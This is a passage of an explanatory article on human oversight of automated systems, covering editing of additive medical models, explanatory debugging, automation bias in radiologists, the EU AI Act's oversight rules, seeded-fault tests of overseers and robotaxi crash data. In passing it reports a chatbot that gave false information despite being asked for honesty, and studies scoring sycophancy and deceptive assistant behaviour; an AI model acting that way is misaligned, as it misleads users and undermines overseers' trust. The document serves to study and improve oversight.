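Real inputs seldom overlap completely, but *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) explains that strong correlation is enough to make their separate contributions hard to estimate and very sensitive to noise. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) show this with data generated from a known formula. They trained one additive model on the three inputs that directly affected the result, and a second with one of those inputs replaced by one that affected the result only indirectly. The average errors were 0.528 and 0.539, so accuracy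 gave little reason to prefer the true explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several equally good models instead of one. A doctor who saw all three rows of the table would notice that wheezing's contribution falls as asthma's rises, and could edit the two together.

Deleting the asthma input and retraining can be worse than setting its term to zero. Caruana and colleagues caution that retraining without an input changes the remaining graphs. Retraining could move the whole −0.7 from asthma to wheezing, and the hospital would still send the same patients home.

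Removing the whole asthma graph may also change the predicted risk for patients without asthma, because Caruana and colleagues centre each term so that it averages zero over the training patients. If 10% of patients have asthma and their term is −0.7, the term for the other 90% is about +0.08. Removing the graph would then lower a non-asthmatic patient's predicted risk from 12.8% to 11.9%.

### Doctors at the controls

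*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing these graphs on a screen. In one session, a machine learning researcher edited the pneumonia model after discussing each change with a doctor. The researcher removed the effect of asthma and raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had been about as low as the risk for people 30 years younger.

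They checked the edits on 5,000 patients from the training data. The change for the over-100s affected 28 of them and turned two correct predictions into false alarms. This lowered overall accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points, but it harmed predictions for 7% of the people affected. The tool also showed that women, who live longer on average, were overrepresented in this group.

Seven data scientists then tried the tool on a model that predicted whether people would repay loans. The model gave applicants with very little debt a lower score than those with somewhat more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people who have hardly borrowed before may be less reliable. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one of them because they thought the model shouldn't give people lower scores for having no debt. Another participant would have asked finance experts first. Editing a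 model can therefore be a decision about values. One participant worried that the tool would let people add any relationship they liked to the model.

### Marking the wrong reason

People who can't edit a graph can still correct a system's reasoning through *explanatory debugging*, in which the software shows why it made a prediction and the user corrects that explanation. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) say in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* that explanations should be accurate and complete without overwhelming people. Users should be able to act on them, see the effect of each change and undo it.

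The prototype sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders by counting words. A bar for each word showed how strongly the word pointed to either folder. Dragging the hockey bar for "Canadian" upwards had the same effect as adding more occurrences of the word to the hockey messages.

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people 30 minutes to improve a classifier that had started with only ten labelled messages. Forty could see and edit its reasons, and 37 could only label more messages. The classifiers were scored from 0 to 1 on how accurately and completely they sorted the messages:

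| | Could edit reasons | Could only label |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| Score with a short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Score with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Editing the classifier's reasons worked better than adding labels when the word list was short, but the much larger number of labels produced a better classifier when every word was included. People who edited reasons also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. Labels in this experiment were easy to get and correct, though. More labels wouldn't have repaired the pneumonia model, because every additional asthma patient who survived in intensive care would have reinforced the error.

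CAIPI, the method in Teso and Kersting (2018), *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, extends the idea to models whose internals nobody can edit by hand. Suppose the kitchen arm's camera software recognises the laptop mostly by the lamp beside it:

1. The software picks an image that it expects to learn from, usually one it is unsure about.
2. It predicts "laptop" and highlights the parts of the image that led to this.
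3. The owner sees that the label is right but the reason is wrong, and marks the lamp.
4. The software makes copies of the image with something else in the lamp's place, all still labelled "laptop".
5. It trains on the copies along with the earlier examples, and returns to step 1.

If the label itself is wrong, the owner only corrects it. The software learns from the copies that the lamp can change without changing the answer.

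Teso and Kersting tested the method on 70,000 pictures of clothing, each with a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade depended on the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained without corrections got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%. The corrections came from a simulated user who marked every patch perfectly, which a real person wouldn't do. In another test, altered copies had little effect on a classifier that could use a right and a wrong rule at the same time.

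CAIPI would also work poorly in the asthma case. Copies of the records with the asthma entry changed would train the model to ignore asthma, but they would still pair wheezing with a good outcome, so the model could learn to treat wheezing as a sign of low risk.

### Giving advice to an opaque model

People can tell a model what to ignore by marking a reason as wrong. Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020), in *LIMEADE*, also let people tell it what to look for, much as McCarthy had imagined for the advice taker. They built their method into a website that recommends computer science papers. The recommender represents each paper as a long list of numbers that readers can't interpret, so a separate, simpler model picks four terms to explain each recommendation. If a user clicks thumbs-up on "agents", the software finds the 100 papers in which that term is most prominent and averages their numbers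 into one made-up paper. It then adds this paper to those the user liked and retrains the recommender.

Twenty-one people tried the recommender with and without this feature. All of them felt more in control with it, and 17 trusted it more. They then rated recommendations from both versions without knowing which was which. The ratings slightly favoured the version without advice, but the difference wasn't significant. In records from 30 feeds on the public website, advice produced a small but significant gain, mostly when users had rated few papers.

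The results with images were similar. When 20 image classifiers started with two examples, advice raised their accuracy by 9.3 percentage points on average, compared with 8.2 for ordinary labels. When the classifiers started with ten examples, advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. People's sense of control is therefore a poor guide to whether their advice has improved a model.

### Do the explanations describe the model?

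CAIPI can work with any program that explains one prediction at a time, and Teso and Kersting chose one called LIME. LIME varies the parts of an example, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The sum approximates the model only near that example. Suppose an opaque model predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma, but only if they are under 60. An explanation for a 45-year-old with asthma would list asthma as a reason, and one for a 75-year-old with asthma wouldn't. Both explanations would be right, but a doctor who saw only the second would miss the model's error.

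The people who build such systems acknowledge these limits. Teso and Kersting note that LIME samples at random and can produce different explanations for the same prediction, so they ran it ten times and kept the parts it identified most often. Kulesza and colleagues warn that explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree describes a different model. Lee and colleagues deliberately made their explanations less faithful, because always showing the most influential terms meant repeating terms the user had already approved and left few new ones to give advice on.

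The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that are readable from the start. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its readers don't know which. Rudin also disputed that readable models have to be less accurate, and the pneumonia results support her view for medical records.

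Readable models can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues urge restraint in calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses, because equally accurate ones can lead to different explanations. Readability may not change what people do, either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reported two experiments in which people were no more likely to follow a clear model with few inputs than an opaque one with many. Some tasks also have no readable inputs. An additive model of a camera image would have a term for every pixel, but a single pixel can't show whether the image contains a laptop.

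Rudin's case for interpretable models is strong for editing when the inputs are features such as age and asthma. A doctor who changes a term in an additive model changes the calculation directly and can work out the new risk by hand. With an opaque model, the doctor can only learn what a correction did by retraining and testing the model.

A model can also have too many terms for a person to check, even if each one is easy to read. Caruana and colleagues trained a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. At a minute per term, checking it would take 74 hours. They sort the terms by how much each contributes to one patient's risk, which leaves fewer than 100 that matter for that patient, but an error that affects few patients could still go unnoticed for years.

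### A chatbot's predicted personality

Large language models are far less readable, but users already edit their behaviour by writing a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested whether seeing the model's internal signals helps people write better system prompts.

For each trait, such as empathy, they gave a small language model opposing instructions and recorded its internal signals as it answered. They averaged the signals for each kind of instruction, and the difference between the two averages gave a direction for that trait. They then scored new prompts by how far the model's signals lay in that direction, and displayed the scores for all the traits as a wheel. In tests on prompts with known levels of each trait, the scores tracked empathy and toxicity well and sycophancy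 moderately, but were a poor measure of the tendency to make things up.

Eighty people each designed a chatbot for emotional support, and about half saw the wheel before they chatted with it. Without seeing the scores, people misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more honesty and less sycophancy than the scores indicated. The researchers compared people's guesses with the scores, not with what the chatbots later said, so errors in the scores may account for some of this gap.

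The wheel didn't noticeably change the designs. People who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for the others, and their final chatbots had similar scores. People who saw the wheel were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet they rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, and they trusted their chatbots more at the end (5.60 compared with 5.13). The gain in trust is uncertain, because the change in trust from before the chat to after it didn't differ significantly between the groups.

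One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the wheel that the chatbot wouldn't prioritize them, and then received false information. The wheel had shown the problem, but the user still needed a way to fix it. An explanation makes a system safer only if it leads someone to make a correct edit, just as a robot's preview helps only if someone acts on it. An explanation that raises trust without improving the system may encourage over-reliance.

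Karny and colleagues suggest letting users adjust a model's internal signals directly, a technique called *steering*. They note that extreme settings made models less capable in earlier work. Wang and colleagues object more broadly that editing the neurons of opaque models reaches only a small part of the behaviour and probably has unknown effects elsewhere.

### Checks for an edit

The editor should test the model on held-out cases, which nobody used to train or edit it. This catches accidental damage, but it can't show whether the asthma edit was right. Suppose 1,000 of the held-out patients have asthma and 63 of them died after the usual intensive care. The original model predicts 63 deaths and the edited one 119, so the edit looks like a mistake. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair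 before doctors use it to choose treatment. The editor should therefore write down beforehand whose predictions ought to change and in which direction, then check that all other predictions stayed the same.

An edit that affects 28 of 5,000 patients barely changes accuracy over all patients. Whoever makes the edit should therefore count the errors among the patients whose predictions changed, and count them separately for groups such as women or the very old.

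GAM Changer records each edit with a time, an identifier and a note, and makes the user confirm every edit before saving the model. One data scientist who used it added their name to the notes. A hospital or lender should require the editor's name and the reason for each edit.

Undoing an edit is easy if the software keeps every version. Retraining on new records is riskier because it can bring back the asthma term without anyone deciding to. The hospital should store its edits separately, then reapply and retest them after each retraining. Restoring an earlier version doesn't help patients who were already sent home because of a faulty one, so the hospital also needs to know which version was used for each patient and whom to call back.

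## Testing whether overseers catch errors

Somebody has to notice that the cup is heading for the laptop before a stop, a takeover or an edit can help. In the kitchen example, most of the errors that got through were ones the person never noticed, but the 80% noticing rate was invented. Measuring the arm's stopping distance, even to the centimetre, doesn't reveal the real rate, so engineers have to test the person at work with the machine.

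### How overseers go wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested errors of commission in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that they rated correctly:

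| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced doctors did better, but even the most experienced group were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers simulated the suggestions, so these figures show how doctors react to supposed AI advice, not how any real product performs.

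Attention also fades with time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did slightly worse after that. A machine can also direct attention away from a problem. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median detection rate for cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag them. Eye tracking showed that they looked less often and more briefly in those cases.

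Skill can decline over months. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Similarly, an owner who hasn't steered the kitchen arm for a year could spot the error in time but still spill the coffee when steering the arm to correct it.

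### Better answers without better error-catching

A team can become more accurate overall while its human member catches hardly any more of the machine's mistakes. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected hard questions on science, logic, long texts and whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. They then picked those on which GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 language model, was least confident. People answered them either unaided or after seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions kept for testing, people answered correctly this often:

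| | Unaided | With the two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model's main answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's main answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The 17-point gain in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 5-point gain in the second could be. When the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22.0% of those cases, compared with 28.9% when they rejected both suggestions. Adopting a suggestion could still lead to a right answer because the second one was sometimes correct. The model alone scored 37.7%, so adding a person barely improved the score. The participants were online workers, and specialists might have caught more errors.

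On the questions about suspicious behaviour, where safety mattered most, the model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed checking. Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts and passing the uncertain parts to people. This failed on the suspicious conversations because the parts covered their subject matter, such as gardening advice, but not whether the assistant was acting deceptively.

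Anyone testing an overseer should therefore report a separate score for the cases where the machine is wrong, because the combined figure of 38.3% would have looked like a success.

### What makes an explanation useful

Explanations can increase over-reliance by making a wrong answer more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. But some experiments have found that explanations reduce over-reliance, and three differences seem to matter.

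One factor is how much effort checking takes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed this with mazes. If software only says which exit a large maze leads to, a person needs a while to check. If it also draws the route, they can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A preview of the kitchen arm's path is similarly quick to check, but the carry could go wrong before a person finished reading a paragraph about the arm's reasons. The effort of fixing an error matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view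 of AI.

The studies also differ in their participants' expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested decision support and found that 9.0% of participants from the general public followed wrong advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy. But the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise doesn't always prevent automation bias.

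It also matters whether the explanation exposes the error. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the rest saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare answer. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI this often:

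| What the AI showed | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| Bare answer | 30.6% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer, so these figures give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' view that the reasoning helped doctors find errors. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a bare answer. That difference of one case in 20 could change a radiologist's score by up to 5 points. It is clearer that the ranked list, which resembles how doctors normally consider a case, led them to follow the top item even when it was wrong.

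Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. This suits a doctor estimating a patient's risk better than someone watching a moving robot arm. It also provides a way to measure over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes recording each first judgement and then counting how many correct ones people abandon after seeing wrong output.

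### When the law requires a human

Governments often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that this can make matters worse. According to Green, people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, such as spotting a faulty risk score, but the policies still make a faulty system look safe. An agency can then go on using the system, and when it fails, the person who was supposed to catch the error gets the blame.

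In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check the points an AI had awarded to 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants checked the tests one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating, yet a university that checked grades this way could truthfully say that a human had overseen the grading.

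The usual reply to Green is that oversight can work if somebody designs the job properly. Sterz and colleagues, as Faas and colleagues report, require an overseer to have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see the risk, control over their own actions (they aren't exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job well. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, turn similar ideas into three conditions for monitoring and two for intervening:

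| Condition | How it could fail in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| The information is available | The display doesn't show the arm's path |
| The overseer detects it | The path is on the screen, but they are reading a message |
| They interpret it correctly | They see the path but think the laptop is a tray |
| They are able to act | They are a guest and don't think they may press the button |
| The intervention is feasible | By the time they press it, the coffee is falling |

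Gaube and colleagues agree with much of Green's criticism. They warn of an illusion of control when an overseer has the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm, and accept that oversight may sometimes be impossible. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it. Both would therefore want oversight to be tested. Without a test, Green's criticism seems right, because nobody can tell whether an overseer is able to prevent harm.

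Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the best-known rule of this kind. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk AI system must let the people assigned to oversee it:

- understand what it can and can't do, and detect malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

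When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the EU AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Act's article on human oversight doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, since a radiologist can know about the bias and still follow the system's suggestion. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it.

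None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 from August 2026 to these dates:

| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as judging whether someone can repay a loan | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, including most robots | Not directly, but matching machinery rules are due by 2 August 2028 |

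The rules don't apply to a system put on the market before its compliance date unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards appear, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

### Planting faults

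A *seeded fault* is an error that a tester plants on purpose to see whether the overseer catches it. Airports already do this. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. For the kitchen arm, the tester could proceed as follows:

1. Choose faults that the arm has really made, and note the moment at which each becomes visible. Include some in which the arm keeps making steady progress, because people tend to step in when progress stalls.
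2. Make them harmless, with cold water in a plastic cup and a dummy laptop. A separate safeguard should halt the arm if the person doesn't.
3. Tell the overseers that there will be tests over the coming weeks, but not when. Promise not to punish anyone for a miss, or they will start guarding against the test instead of the fault.
4. Spread the faults at random over full shifts, including the last hour, at about the rate at which real ones occur.
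5. Record every detection, every false alarm and the time from the visible error to the person's action.
6. Assign the display or explanation to half of the shifts at random, and use the same mix of faults with and without it.

False alarms matter because an overseer who stopped every carry would have a perfect detection rate. Suppose the arm makes a carry every two minutes, or 240 in an eight-hour shift, and 4% of them, about 10, go wrong. An overseer who catches eight of those but also stops 5% of the sound carries will stop about 12 carries unnecessarily. A display that causes many false alarms may also do harm later, once people learn to ignore it.

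The average time to act can hide failures. If nine people react in half a second and the tenth takes six seconds, the average is about one second, even though the tenth person acted too late to save the laptop. The share of faults on which the person acted before the deadline is a better measure. For each miss, the tester should also identify which of the five conditions failed, because more training won't help a guest who saw the error but didn't dare to press the button.

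### How many faults to plant

Suppose the overseer catches all 60 seeded faults. If their true miss rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result still leaves plausible:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 60 = 5%

Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a shortcut called the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 60 catches out of 60, the overseer could still be missing one fault in 20. Lowering the upper limit on the miss rate to 1% takes about 300 catches in a row, as in the test of the stop. A single miss in 60 raises the limit from 5% to about 8%.

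A good overseer may well fail a test that plants 60 faults and allows no misses. Someone whose true miss rate is 2% has only a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of catching all 60. A tester should therefore set the acceptable miss rate in advance and plant enough faults that an overseer can miss a few and still pass.

Comparing two displays requires even more faults. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90% in the share of faults caught, the tester needs about 200 faults with the display and 200 without it. With faults in 4% of carries, that means 5,000 carries in each condition, or about 21 shifts.

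These sums treat the result for each fault as independent, but the results aren't independent if they all come from the same person. Sixty catches by one careful overseer on the morning shift are weak evidence of how well a tired colleague would do at night. It is better to plant three faults each for 20 people than 60 for one, and to include the people who will do the job.

### Why frequent faults flatter the overseer

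A test with 60 faults takes 1,500 carries, or about six shifts, when 4% of carries go wrong. If the arm improves until only one carry in 1,000 goes wrong, the same test takes 60,000 carries, or 250 shifts. Testers will be tempted to shorten it by planting faults more often, which makes overseers look better than they are.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and need more convincing when they do see something. A tester who planted faults in half of the carries might report a detection rate of 93% for an overseer who would catch only 70% of faults in normal use.

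The mammogram experiment probably has this problem too. The AI's suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases (30%), so attentive readers had many chances to learn that it was unreliable. Readers working with a more accurate AI might be even less likely to catch its errors.

One way around this is to plant faults at several rates, such as 10%, 3% and 1%, and see how quickly detection falls. Another is to keep planting a few faults indefinitely and add up the results over months. Permanent testing also keeps people more alert, because they come across more errors than the machine alone would produce. But the measured detection rate then holds only while the tests continue, and will probably drop if the owner stops planting faults to save money.

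### One person, many machines

As robots improve, companies will want one person to oversee several. Suppose each arm needs help 2% of the time, for example one minute in every 50, and that the person can help only one arm at a time. With ten arms, two or more need help at the same moment only 1.6% of the time, which sounds harmless. But what matters is the chance that the person is busy when an arm calls. That is the chance that at least one of the other nine needs help:

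1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%

If an arm that gets no immediate help does its damage, this reduces the chance of acting in time. With the other figures from the kitchen example unchanged, the results are:

| Arms per person | Person already busy when an arm needs help | Harmful errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 29% |
| 5 | 8% | 34% |
| 10 | 17% | 41% |
| 20 | 32% | 51% |

Shorter takeovers would help, as would fewer arms. If each takeover lasted 30 seconds instead of a minute, only 9% of calls would come while the person overseeing ten arms was busy.

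The table assumes that the person still spots 80% of errors on every arm, which is optimistic. Suppose they look at ten screens in turn, for two seconds each. If an error is visible for two seconds, there is only a 20% chance that they will be looking at the right screen at some point while it is visible. They would have to rely on the arms to call for help, but an arm that doesn't take laptops into account won't call when it carries a cup over one.

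The table also assumes that the arms need help independently of one another. Arms that run the same policy will tend to fail together, for example after a bad update or when the lighting changes. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights, and a large number of Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests to remote staff at about the same time to confirm what to do. Waymo said the surge delayed some answers, and stopped cars held up traffic. Averages from an ordinary day would not have predicted the surge.

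A machine is safest if it can wait without doing harm. An arm that puts its cup down on a clear spot and calls for help loses only time while the person is busy elsewhere. An arm that is pouring can't wait, so it needs an exit state that works without help. The tester should plant some faults in pairs and some during a takeover, and count those separately. If the person catches the second fault much less often, they are overseeing too many machines. Whether a company's accident figures improve is a separate question, which crash records can help answer.

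## Measuring whether harm falls

An overseer can catch every seeded fault and the household may still be no safer. What matters to the household is whether it has fewer burns and ruined laptops than it would have had with a plainer arm. Finding out means comparing the same machine with and without the design, doing the same jobs:

harm prevented = harm per hour without the design − harm per hour with it

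The last term has to include any harm that the interventions cause. Suppose the plain arm ruins ten things in 10,000 hours. An arm that shows previews and learns from pushes ruins four, but two people hurt a hand while reaching in to push it. A maker who reports only that the design prevented six losses overstates its benefit.

None of the designs described so far has evidence of this kind. Saunders and colleagues made the right comparison by counting catastrophes with and without a blocker, but the catastrophes were in Atari games. Kelly and colleagues counted a real car's collisions, but the parked cars it hit were simulated. Legible movement, previews, learning from pushes and training on takeovers have only laboratory results, such as faster guesses about the robot's goal, less pushing or higher success rates. Engineers have reliability tests for stops, and doctors have checked edited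 models against old records, but neither method measures how many people were hurt.

Driverless cars offer the best real-world data, because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads and US companies have to report their crashes.

### Staff who advise and staff who drive

When a Waymo driverless car gets stuck, remote staff can give it guidance, which its software can accept or reject. Tesla's remote staff can also drive the company's cars. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), Waymo wrote that it had never used remote driving. Its closest tool lets trained staff move a stuck car forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, and Waymo said it had used this only in training.

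A car that takes advice from people may reject good advice or accept bad advice. A remote driver sees the road only through cameras, can't feel how the car responds, and sends commands over a mobile network that delays them. With a half-second delay, a car going 9 mph travels two metres before it responds.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, collects reports of crashes in which an automated system was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reviews the data released in November 2026. Tesla's robotaxis had 43 crashes from July 2025 to September 2026. A safety monitor was aboard in 19 of them, two of which injured somebody. The other 24 happened without a monitor, after Tesla began removing monitors in January 2026.

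A remote operator was driving in five of the 43 crashes. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* lists them:

| When and where | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | About 0.4 mph |
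| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster | About 1 mph |

Monitors were aboard in the first two cases. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, they sat behind the wheel, but other reports on the Austin service say its monitors sat in the passenger seat, where a person can't easily steer away from a fence. In four of the five cases, according to Motorhead, the car had stopped or couldn't go on before the remote operator took control. Motorhead found no crash with a remote operator driving among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

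Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That would be true however well the operators drove, since an intervention that goes smoothly produces no crash report. Five collisions would be a rate of 5% if the operators had driven 100 times, but 0.01% if they had driven 50,000 times. Tesla doesn't disclose how often they drive, so nobody outside the company can work out the rate.

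The same problem affects Tesla's newest model, the Cybercab. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight reported crashes within about two months of the car's launch, four involving driverless cars and four involving cars with a human supervisor. We can't tell from these equal counts whether supervision helped without knowing how many miles each group drove. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel.

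### What nine crashes can show

In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs reports nine crashes between July and November 2025 in an estimated 500,000 miles, all with monitors aboard. That is about one crash per 55,000 miles.

Nine is a small number, so luck could have moved it a long way. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a fixed distance follows a Poisson distribution:

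P(k crashes) = mᵏ × exp(−m) ÷ k!

Here m is the average number of crashes that cars with the same true crash rate would have in 500,000 miles. Two values of m mark the edges of what is plausible:

- If m were 4.12, the chance of nine or more crashes would be only 2.5%.
- If m were 17.1, the chance of nine or fewer would be only 2.5%.

Over 500,000 miles, the 95% interval for the crash rate runs from one crash per 29,000 miles to one per 121,000. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about half to about twice the one in the headlines, even if every crash and mile is recorded correctly.

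In the later driverless period, the cars crashed 24 times in nearly 2 million miles, or about once per 83,000 miles, with an interval from roughly 56,000 to 130,000 miles. The observed crash rate was lower after Tesla removed the monitors, but the two intervals overlap, and the software, cities and season had also changed. These figures therefore don't show whether the monitors helped.

### Why the human comparison misleads

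Jacobs compares crash rates for Tesla and US drivers, though the two rates measure different things. Tesla's rate is one crash per 55,000 miles. The rate for US drivers is one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one per 200,000 after allowing for crashes that drivers don't report. People look much safer by either figure, and chance alone can't explain the gap.

Robotaxi companies report minor crashes that most drivers would not report to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them.

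The national figure also includes freeways, where drivers cover many miles with few crashes. On non-freeway roads in the four urban areas the institute studied, human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one per 246,000 miles.

If 22% of Tesla's nine crashes were serious enough to report, that would be about two, or one per 250,000 miles, which would make Tesla's cars look about as safe as human drivers. With only two crashes, though, the interval runs from one per 69,000 miles to one per 2 million, so the cars could be crashing more than three times as often as people or only one-eighth as often. The 22% may also be too low for Tesla, because NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025. If five of the nine were serious enough, the rate would be one per 100,000 miles, about two and a half times the human rate.

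Crash reports can change. Tesla first described a July 2025 crash at 2 mph as "property damage only", then amended the report to add that somebody had gone to hospital, according to Fortune (2026). Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concludes that most of the first 17 crashes were not the automated system's fault. Those crashes still belong in the comparison, because the human figures also include drivers whom somebody else hit.

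### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which makes a much better comparison possible. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 crash records from all companies and removed duplicates, cases on private property and cases that weren't crashes. After they also set aside minor crashes, 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars remained, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's own figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles.

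| Crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute, crashes worth reporting | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Institute, crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo, crashes with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

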